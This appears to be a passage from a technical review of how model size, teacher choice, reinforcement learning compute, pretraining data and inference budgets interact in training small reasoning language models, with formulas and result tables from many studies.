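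*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what small students fail to use, by giving Qwen3 models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and checking whether they could finish it. On the same 1,000 solutions, the success rate rose from 71.0% for a 0.6B model to 85.5% at 1.7B and 91.9% at 4B. Most of the improvement came from solutions that were hard for the smallest model to continue. A student that can't continue a solution from halfway may learn its wording without learning the method. But larger models would also solve more of these problems unaided, so greater ability explains part of the rise.

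More elaborate teaching material does not always give a better student either. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained students on debates among several copies of a teacher. Using more copies mainly helped the larger students, and adding more traces did not by itself improve results.

### Many solutions from a cheaper model

If a strong teacher helps mainly by supplying more correct solutions, a smaller model may be able to supply them using less compute. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, before long reasoning traces became common. For solutions of equal length, one sample from a 27B model takes as much compute as three from a 9B model. They used equal compute to sample solutions from Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B, discarded those with wrong final answers, and trained three students on each set.

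A weaker model can be the better teacher if it is cheaper and can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose it solves a problem on 30% of attempts and the stronger model on 50%. Three attempts by the weaker model produce at least one correct solution 66% of the time, compared with 50% for one attempt by the stronger model. But on a harder problem, where the rates are 1% and 10%, three attempts by the weaker model succeed only 3% of the time, compared with 10% for one attempt by the stronger model. The weaker model is therefore the better choice only if it has a reasonable chance of solving the problems that matter.

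On the MATH training problems, the 9B model's samples solved 11% more problems than the 27B model's at the smaller budget and 6% more at the larger. They also contained about twice as many different correct solutions per problem. However, 7% more of the solutions had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Students trained on the 9B model's solutions still scored a relative 2% to 6% higher on MATH. Even the 27B model learned more from the 9B model's solutions than from its own.

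The researchers repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, using prices because the models' sizes were secret. Thirty-five solutions from Flash cost as much as one from the more capable Pro. At equal cost, students trained on Flash solutions did 11% to 32% better, in relative terms, than students trained on Pro solutions. They still did better with only five Flash solutions for each Pro solution, at about 15% of the price.

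The weaker model's advantage as a teacher depended on giving both models equal budgets and usually on checking answers. When each Gemma model produced one solution per problem, the stronger model's data was better. The stronger Gemma model's data was also slightly better when Bansal and colleagues did not check the solutions, although data from Flash, the weaker Gemini model, still beat data from Pro. Results for programming were mixed.

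Later work supports part of this conclusion. In Yang's table, when each teacher supplies the same number of traces, a 4B teacher is about as good as a 671B one for the 14B student and clearly better for the smaller Qwen students. But that 4B model is not weak, since it scores 87.3% on the test problems. The equal-compute calculation has also become less reliable, because it assumes that both models write solutions of similar length, and reasoning models differ greatly in how much they write.

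### On-policy distillation

A student trained only to copy solutions gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier theory showing that, in the worst case, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the answer's length.

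In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher scores them. At each token, the common version of the method calculates

r = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

for the token the student wrote. Training makes the token more likely if r is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 2%, r is −3.2, so the student learns to avoid it. The student then writes new solutions, and the process repeats. Unlike a check of the final answer, this gives the student feedback on every step.

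Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested how the results of distillation depend on the sizes of the teacher and the student. They paired Qwen2.5 teachers and students of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters in all 25 combinations. They trained the teachers with reinforcement learning on 14,800 problems from GSM8K and MATH, then trained the students on the same problems. The test set was a separate 6,300 problems.

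Accuracy rose steadily at first in every run. Later it levelled off in some runs and fell in others. Where it fell, the teacher's scores for the student's answers kept rising, so the student was getting better at matching the teacher while getting worse at mathematics. Bao and colleagues therefore compared the highest accuracy each student reached, G. They fitted this law to the remaining error:

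1 − G = 0.97·N_S^(−0.30)·N_T^0.27·(1 − G_T)^0.95

Sizes are in billions of parameters, and G_T is the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is larger than the student, the law uses the size and accuracy of a teacher equal in size to the student. When the law was refitted without the largest student or the largest teacher, it predicted the omitted results to within about 0.7 percentage points.

The student's error is almost proportional to the teacher's error. But the exponent on teacher size, N_T, is positive, so of two equally accurate teachers, the smaller gives the better student. To check this, the researchers trained a 7B student with each of two teachers. The student reached 73.8% with a 3B teacher that was taken from early in its reinforcement learning and scored 66.0%, and 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5B teacher that scored only 63.6%. The 3B teacher had completed only a tenth of its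 training, so the difference may depend on how much reinforcement learning each teacher had received as well as on its size.

### Teacher size against student size

The 0.5B student did best with a 3B teacher, scoring 40.8%, compared with 39.0% with a 7B teacher and 37.7% with a 14B one. The law predicts about 39% in all three cases because its prediction stops changing once the teacher is as large as the student. It therefore accounts for the lack of improvement with larger teachers, but not for the decline. Sampling error from the 6,300 test questions is about 0.6 points per score (one standard error), too little to explain a 3-point drop, though each teacher-student pair had only one training run.

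The 14B student improved with every increase in teacher size, from 77.7% with a 0.5B teacher to 87.3% with a 14B one. The table shows how many percentage points students gained over their starting scores, for the 17 pairs with published gains:

| Student | 0.5B teacher | 1.5B teacher | 3B teacher | 7B teacher | 14B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 23.3 | – | – | – |
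| 1.5B | 14.2 | 24.6 | 24.8 | – | – |
| 3B | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 | – | – |
| 7B | 11.7 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 20.3 | – |
| 14B | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 14.5 |

A student gets most of the gain from a teacher its own size, and sometimes from a smaller one. The 7B student learned as much from the 3B teacher as from the 7B one.

#### Students that surpass their teachers

Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its best score was higher than the teacher's. Some of these students already outscored their teachers before learning from them. For example, the 14B student rose from about 73% to 77.7% with a 0.5B teacher that scored 39.8%. The 7B student is a better example because it started at about 60%, below its 3B teacher's 73.6%, and reached 80.3%. The small teacher had learned useful habits from reinforcement learning, and the larger student could combine them with knowledge the teacher lacked.

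This kind of transfer depends on the student writing its own solutions. When Bao and colleagues first trained the 14B student to copy solutions from the 0.5B teacher, one pass lowered its accuracy by 32 points. Even after on-policy distillation, the student's best score was 19.4 points lower than without the copying. The 27B model in Bansal's experiment did benefit from copying a smaller model, but that model was much closer to it in ability and the researchers had removed the wrong answers.

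A variant of the method rewards only what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher, by comparing the teacher's probabilities with those from before that training. With the 0.5B teacher, this added another 2 to 4 points to most of the larger students' best scores. Every chain that passed skills up through increasingly large models ended slightly below direct training with the 0.5B teacher.

The evidence covers one model family, fairly easy mathematics and answers of up to 2,000 tokens. Bao and colleagues also found that applying reinforcement learning directly to the larger student gave better results than any smaller teacher did. A small teacher is appealing because a developer can train it once and use it for several larger students.

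### How much student size a teacher can replace

Yang's experiment lets us directly compare choosing a better teacher with choosing a larger student. The Qwen2.5-3B student scored 34.2% with the best of its 11 teachers, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.2% with the worst of the same 11. In the newer Qwen3 family, the 4B student scored at most 61.9%. The 14B student scored lower than that with one of the 11 teachers, and at least 66.7% with each of the other ten.

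Selecting traces carefully did not close the gap. For each problem, Yang and colleagues chose the trace with the lowest rank-surprisal ratio from 33 candidates pooled from all the teachers. The 4B student then scored 61.4%, slightly below its result with the best single teacher, and the 14B student scored 78.6%.

As in Ren's experiments, better pretraining could make up for a smaller size. With each of the 11 teachers, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the older Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B. A developer choosing a small student should therefore compare base models before teachers.

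A small student can still benefit from more data, as the 8B student in *NaturalThoughts* did with a single teacher. But when the student and the amount of data stay the same, the gains from making the teacher stronger run out early.

Large students also benefit more from the extra compute that a larger teacher requires. In on-policy distillation, each token takes about 2 operations per student parameter to generate, 2 per teacher parameter to score and 6 per student parameter to train on. For the 0.5B student, replacing the 3B teacher with the 14B one multiplies compute per token by 3.2 and lowers the best score by 3.1 points. For the 14B student, replacing the 0.5B teacher with the 14B one adds about 24% to compute per token, excluding the teacher's own training, and raises the best score by 9.6 points.

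## Reinforcement learning: model size against number of problems

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without solutions from a teacher. The developer supplies problems whose answers a program can check, and the model learns from its own attempts. Bao and colleagues trained their small teachers this way before distilling them. In the widest comparison of model sizes, larger models gained more from the same problems than smaller ones. But larger models have also had more pretraining, and experiments with models trained from scratch suggest that pretraining data affects how fast a model improves at least as much as size does.

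### How a model learns from its own attempts

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation.
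4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of a model's eight answers to a problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has only an 8% chance of getting both right and wrong answers in eight attempts. At a 10% success rate the chance is 57%, and at 50% it is 99%. A model that can already solve some of the problems therefore learns more from the same set.

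The training data consists of the problems and the model's attempts at them. A developer can get more data by finding new problems, sampling more attempts at each one, or making more passes over the same set. Each attempt takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so a larger model can make fewer attempts with the same amount of compute.

### How much models of different sizes learn from each problem

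Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, on about 50,000 mathematics problems ordered from easy to hard. They used both base and instruction-tuned versions, ran each configuration three times, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems of the same kind. Their "test loss", L, is the share of wrong answers, not the prediction loss of earlier sections. It followed

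log L = −k(N)·log X + E(N)

where X is either the number of training problems or the compute used for reinforcement learning. E(N) sets the height of the line and has a separate value for each model. The slope k(N) measures how fast the model learns:

k(N) = Kmax/(1 + N0/N)

The slope k is half of Kmax when N equals N0 and three quarters of Kmax when N is 3·N0. Tripling the model's size from N0 therefore raises the slope by half, and any further increase in size can raise it by at most another third.

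With X as the number of problems, one fit for the base models gives Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 11.5 billion. Multiplying the number of problems by ten multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). The two middle columns below are calculated from those constants, and the last shows measured accuracy at the end of training.

| Model | k | Errors removed by ten times as many problems | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
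| 0.5B | 0.006 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 3B | 0.028 | 6% | 18.2% |
| 7B | 0.051 | 11% | 33.8% |
| 14B | 0.074 | 16% | 45.0% |
| 32B | 0.099 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72B | 0.116 | 24% | 60.7% |

More problems are a poor substitute for a larger model here. Even if the 7B model kept improving along its current trend indefinitely, it would need dozens of times as many problems to match the 14B model.

Larger models also usually did better at equal compute, but the 72B model trailed the 32B model at first because the same budget gave the 32B model more than twice as much training. These budgets exclude pretraining compute, so the results apply to a developer choosing among free base models, as in the fine-tuning comparisons.

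The advantage of size flattened beyond 32B, but only one model in the experiment was larger than that. Estimates of N0 for the Qwen models range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion depending on the fit, so the limit Kmax is an extrapolation. The law also has no formula for E(N), so it can predict how fast a new model will improve but not how accurate it will be.

#### Other models and other subjects

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four Llama 3 models of 1B to 70B parameters, and the same formula fitted well, but with different constants. With Llama's values (Kmax = 0.091 and N0 = 12.7 billion), the 70B model has a slope of 0.077. The fit for instruction-tuned Qwen models gives the same slope at about 24 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model learns from a problem.

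The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME, but hardly to programming or to graduate-level questions across many subjects. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse as training continued. Improving reasoning in general would require training problems from more than one subject.

### Reusing problems

Tan and colleagues tested repetition by fixing the total number of problems a model worked through and drawing them from smaller and smaller subsets. Using each problem up to 25 times did little harm, but using each one 100 times led to clear overfitting. If the total is 50,000, 25 uses each means 2,000 distinct problems, and 100 uses each means 500.

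In pretraining, repeating the same text starts to do noticeable harm after about four passes. Reinforcement learning probably tolerates more repetition because the model writes new attempts at each problem on every pass, and so trains on different text each time.

The number of distinct problems still limits how much compute is useful. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide a compute budget among problems per batch, attempts per problem and training steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget. It reached 512 with 6,000 fairly easy problems, but only 256 with 500 problems, where 512 led to overfitting. The best number was lower on hard problems because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved.

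Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found a different drawback of repetition. They trained a 1B model on 100,000 problems, and its accuracy was highest after 8 to 16 passes. But the share of test problems it solved at least once in 16 tries fell after 4 passes. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but stopped solving some that it had previously solved only occasionally.

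### Where longer runs level off

The law that Tan and colleagues fitted implies that errors keep falling by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. Longer runs level off instead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours, making several passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems. For a fixed model and problem set, the share of correct answers R followed an S-shaped curve:

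R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely.

They also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, which had a higher performance ceiling. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added these results, the larger model matched the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the pattern in the Qwen experiments, but the two models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

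The ceiling also depends on details of the training method. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling for the 8B model from 52% to 61%. In Tan's experiment, increasing model size from 14B to 32B also gained nine points, although on a different test.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 7B at equal compute on a much smaller scale. They found no single best way to divide compute among a larger model, more attempts and more updates. The best division depended on the budget, the kind of reward, and whether they judged the final answers or the reasoning. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found a simpler rule for game-playing agents that learn without pretraining. The best model size grows with compute C roughly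 as C^0.44, not far from the exponent for pretraining language models.

### What the base model contributes

Tan and colleagues treat parameter count as the only variable in their comparison because the Qwen2.5 models share an architecture. The models also share a data recipe, so a larger model has used more pretraining compute on similar text and starts reinforcement learning with higher accuracy. That higher accuracy alone would give it more to learn from, according to the calculation for groups of eight answers. The slope k(N) therefore combines the effect of size with the effect of what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

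Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1B or 4B parameters, which let them vary size and pretraining separately. They pretrained the models in the table below on educational web pages, then trained them on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical. They then used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. The scores are average accuracies on MATH and a cleaned version of GSM8K.

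| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 80B | 80 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1B | 160B | 160 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1B | 320B | 320 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4B | 80B | 20 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4B | 160B | 40 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

Reinforcement learning added between 4.4 and 6.0 points in every row, so the differences in the last column mostly existed before it began. The 1B model trained on 320 billion tokens and the 4B model trained on 80 billion used the same pretraining compute. The 1B model had the higher final score, even though the 4B model used four times as much compute in the mathematical stage. When both were trained on 160 billion tokens, the 4B model scored far higher.

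Qi and colleagues conclude that a larger model helps only once it has had enough pretraining data. The exact threshold is doubtful. By Hoffmann's formula, a 4B model should have a lower loss than a 1B model even when both train on 80 billion tokens, and a single poor run could explain why the 4B model scored lower in mathematics.

Training on mathematical text had a clearer effect. Without the extra 50 billion tokens of it, the 1B model sometimes performed worse after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone. The benefit of reinforcement learning tended to grow as the model saw more mathematics. When the researchers divided 100,000 problems between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mathematics scores rose as the share used for fine-tuning increased to about 70%. Scores in other subjects were highest when 90% of the problems were used for reinforcement learning.

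#### Targeted data against a larger model

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) more directly compared enlarging the model with adding training data. They started from a 1B model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. In one variant they added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, and in another they trained a 4B model on the original text. They then applied reinforcement learning to each without fine-tuning it first.

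The extra data increased the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH much more than the larger model did, even though the data raised pretraining compute by only about 20% and the larger model quadrupled it. The 4B model still scored higher than the original 1B model after reinforcement learning, but mainly because it started higher. Developers should therefore compare final scores as well as gains.

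Reinforcement learning also worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised the 1B model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on such early checkpoints failed. Across checkpoints, the share of test problems a base model could solve at least once in several tries predicted its score after reinforcement learning well. Unlike in *EvoLM*, that share rose during reinforcement learning. It fell only when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on solutions, so the decline may come partly from combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

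#### Pretraining tokens and the speed of learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary size and data more widely than would be affordable with ordinary text. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles to four of the sizes. For pretraining loss L, the share of puzzles solved followed

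score = f(L) + g(N, D)·log(C_RL/C_ref)

C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts pretraining loss into a score at that reference amount, and lower loss almost always meant a higher score. The function g is the speed of improvement, which depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens, D, and only weakly on model size.

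This seems to conflict with Tan's result, where speed depended on size. But if every Qwen2.5 model trained on a similar number of tokens, Tan's experiment could not have detected an effect of tokens. The two studies also measure speed differently, one by the fractional fall in errors and the other by points gained.

Shen and colleagues used their formula to find the best way to divide compute. The share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50M model to 28% for a 680M one. The best split between parameters and pretraining tokens stayed close to the one that minimises pretraining loss, so accounting for reinforcement learning did not require an unusually large or small model. A 1B language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text showed the same benefits from longer pretraining. They did not vary its size, so the evidence that parameters have a weak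 effect comes only from chess.

### Whether overtraining makes later training harder

Pretraining a small model on more tokens can make it perform worse after fine-tuning, even if the base model improves. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version.

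In experiments with much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can erase more of what an overtrained model has learned. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1B model, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show the decline.

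They left reinforcement learning to later work, and *EvoLM* only partly answers the question. Doubling the 1B model's pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens raised its final mathematics score from 17.5% to 20.1%. Outside mathematics, majority-vote accuracy over 16 answers fell from 31.6% to 29.9%. More pretraining brought only small gains by that point, but the mathematics results show no harm.

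The cause may also be avoidable. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the learning rate, which usually falls towards the end of pretraining. The smaller steps take the model to a point where its loss rises steeply if later training moves the parameters. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate improves pretraining scores but makes the model less adaptable.

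Rofin and colleagues tested four 1B models and found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of the models' general abilities for the same fit to the new data. A developer with a heavily overtrained small model can therefore try a lower learning rate before paying for a larger model.

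## How the cost of running a model changes its best size

A developer trains a model once, but every answer the model gives takes more compute. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about 6. Running it has therefore used as much compute as training did when it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. Chinchilla would reach that point after 4.2 trillion tokens. A model that will serve many users, or make many attempts at each problem, should be smaller than training compute alone would suggest. A smaller model saves less compute, or none, if it needs far more tokens to reach an answer.

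### Counting the tokens a model will serve

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use to Hoffmann's law. They fixed the loss a developer wants to reach and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute:

minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens, in prompts and answers, that the model will process over its lifetime. Enlarging the model raises both terms, while training on more text raises only the first. The condition for the best split becomes

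a·A/N^a = (1 + D_inf/(3D))·b·B/D^b

Unlike the cost of generating training text, the cost of use makes the best model smaller and its training longer.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30B model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens with it. Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann's original constants to calculate that a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much text would use 28% less total compute. With the corrected constants, the model would have about 12B parameters, train on 4.3 times the compute-optimal amount of text, and use about 43% less compute.

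A model's size can affect total cost more than total compute. A model generates tokens one at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that generation runs at 1% of the chip's peak speed and training at 50%. Training a compute-optimal 70B model and using it to serve 2 trillion tokens takes only 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but under these assumptions it costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

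These savings are possible only if small models keep improving far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, the researchers trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The 150M model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio they tried only at that size. But a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of more text at higher ratios, so the calculated savings are probably too large.

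### Several attempts at each problem

Sardana's law covers models that answer each request once. A model can also make several attempts at a problem, and researchers usually measure the result with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average of this formula's result over all the problems. Averaging p first and then applying the formula gives too high a figure. If a model never solves half the problems and solves the other half on 20% of attempts, its average success rate is 10%. Putting 10% into the formula gives 65% for ten attempts, but the true score is 45%, because extra attempts don't help with the half it never solves.

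Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combined pass@k with Hoffmann's law. Their Train-to-Test laws choose model size, training tokens and number of samples together. The simpler version minimises

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

subject to 6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf. Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) on a task, and G and g are fitted constants. C_train is the training budget, and C_inf is the inference budget for each token of the answer.

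A developer who uses the whole inference budget can draw k = C_inf/(2N) samples, so halving the model's size doubles the number of samples. The condition for the best size becomes

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b + g·G/k^g

The last term is new, and it makes the best model smaller and more overtrained. A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly and accounts for some problems being harder than others. Under this version, the best model is even more overtrained.

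The table below uses the budgets from the paper's main test, 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and 2 × 10^9 for inference. The last column is the success rate per sample needed for a 50% chance of at least one right answer.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Samples | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37M | 3,100 | 27 | 2.5% |
| 84M | 600 | 12 | 5.7% |
| 149M | 190 | 6.7 | 9.8% |
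| 455M | 21 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 901M | 5 | 1.1 | 46% |

The 37M model can be right on only 3% of its attempts and still do better by this measure than a 901M model that is right 46% of the time.

### Testing the Train-to-Test laws

Roberts and colleagues used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from Porian's study and trained another 21 on far more tokens per parameter. Two scaling laws fitted to the first 85 predicted the results of the 21 overtrained models with average errors of 2.8% for the simpler law and 8.4% for the other. Both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

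They then compared the best overtrained model with the compute-optimal one on eight tasks, with equal training and inference budgets. These are the pass@k scores, with model sizes in brackets:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
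| Commonsense causes | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ (science) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

The overtrained models also scored higher after fine-tuning on the three science tasks, although the best number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat. This fits the earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. On SciQ, for example, training on the answers alone raised the scores to 66.8% for an 84M model and 57.6% for a 347M one, a much smaller relative gap than before fine-tuning.

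The result for simple reasoning is weaker than it looks. A typical problem gives the model the text "I have 5 toys. I give away 2 toys" and the working up to "5 minus 2 equals", so the model only has to supply the 3. A program guessing digits at random would find a one-digit answer within 27 tries 94% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, the 37M model could score 57.9% by being right on only 3% of its attempts.

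The science scores are so low because the researchers used the probability of the exact reference answer, without showing the model the options. The 901M model was also trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, so by the usual rule of thumb it was too large for the compute used to train it.

The experiment shows that the best model size depends on the number of samples, and the algebra would hold at any scale, but how far the best size moves for a large reasoning model is unknown. Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to 10^25 operations, about 400,000 times the largest budget they tested.

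### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any sample is right, even if nobody can tell which one. This is reasonable for formal proofs, which a computer can check. For most questions, however, someone has to choose one of the sampled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the chosen answers.

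The simplest way to choose among samples is to take the most common answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that with this method, adding samples eventually stops helping, because a rare correct answer never wins the vote. If a small model is right on 3% of its attempts, the correct answer will usually be too rare to win.

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They drew four samples per problem and tried several ways of choosing among them. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

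| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Most common of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| The model checks its own samples | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b picks a sample | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| At least one of four is right (pass@4) | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The models checked their own answers poorly, and on GSM8K they were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. The two checkers in the table followed different instructions, but gpt-oss-120b also beat the vote on all three benchmarks when given the same instructions as the small models. Half the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to check, but its advantage held on the unaltered half too.

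A stronger checker can therefore close most of the gap, but its compute should count toward the inference budget. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well gpt-oss-120b answers the questions on its own. If it did better alone than the small models did with its help, there would be less reason to use the small models.

More samples cannot fully make up for an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts a share T of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones, and the system returns an answer the checker has accepted. By a formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), accuracy cannot exceed

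p·T/(p·T + (1 − p)·F)

however many samples the model draws. With T at 90% and F at 10%, the limit is 90% for a model that is right half the time, 50% for one that is right on 10% of attempts, and 22% for one that is right on 3%.

F can also be higher for a weak model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed a standard set of tests but failed a thorough one. If a stronger model's single attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are, no amount of resampling will make the weak model as accurate.

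### Smaller models can write longer answers

The Train-to-Test inference budget also leaves out the length of the answer. If each attempt takes T tokens, k attempts need about 2N·k·T of compute. Most of the Train-to-Test tasks needed answers of only a few words, so T hardly mattered. But it matters a great deal for reasoning models. Across the runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the inference cost.

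*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and answer length on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Its results include four Qwen3.5 models. The 9B model is dense, and the other three are mixtures of experts. The table shows operations, calculated at 2 per active parameter for each token. It also shows the cost per correct answer, which is the researchers' estimate of each run's cost, at listed prices for output tokens, divided by the number of correct answers.

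| Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Operations per answer | Cost of run | Cost per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B | 9B | 21.5% | 116,200 | 2.1 × 10^15 | $3.5 | 8.1 cents |
| 35B | 3B | 46.0% | 43,400 | 0.26 × 10^15 | $8.7 | 9.5 cents |
| 122B | 10B | 53.5% | 23,600 | 0.47 × 10^15 | $9.8 | 9.2 cents |
| 397B | 17B | 67.5% | 26,200 | 0.89 × 10^15 | $12.3 | 9.1 cents |

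The 9B model has about a forty-fourth as many parameters as the 397B model but uses a little over half as much compute per token, because the larger model activates only 17 billion parameters for each token. The 9B model therefore saves compute only if its answers are less than 1.9 times as long as the larger model's. They were 2.5 times as long in programming, 3.0 times in science and 5.6 times in mathematics. Overall, it used 2.4 times as much compute per answer and was right less than a third as often.

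If the 397B model had been dense but given answers of the same length, the 9B model would have used only a tenth of its compute. Longer answers therefore reduce a small model's compute advantage over a large dense model, and can make it use more compute than a large sparse one. The 9B run was still by far the cheapest, because prices also depend on the memory a model occupies and on the market. But it cost only about 11% less per correct answer than the 397B model.

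OckBench probably exaggerates how much longer smaller models' answers are than larger models'. Du and colleagues selected the problems on which models varied most in the number of tokens they used. They also had models choose the most likely token at every step, which can make a model repeat itself endlessly. The 9B model averaged 200,000 tokens on the mathematics problems and solved 9% of them, so many of its answers may have been mostly repetition. Length also didn't fall steadily with size, since the 397B model wrote slightly more than the 122B one.

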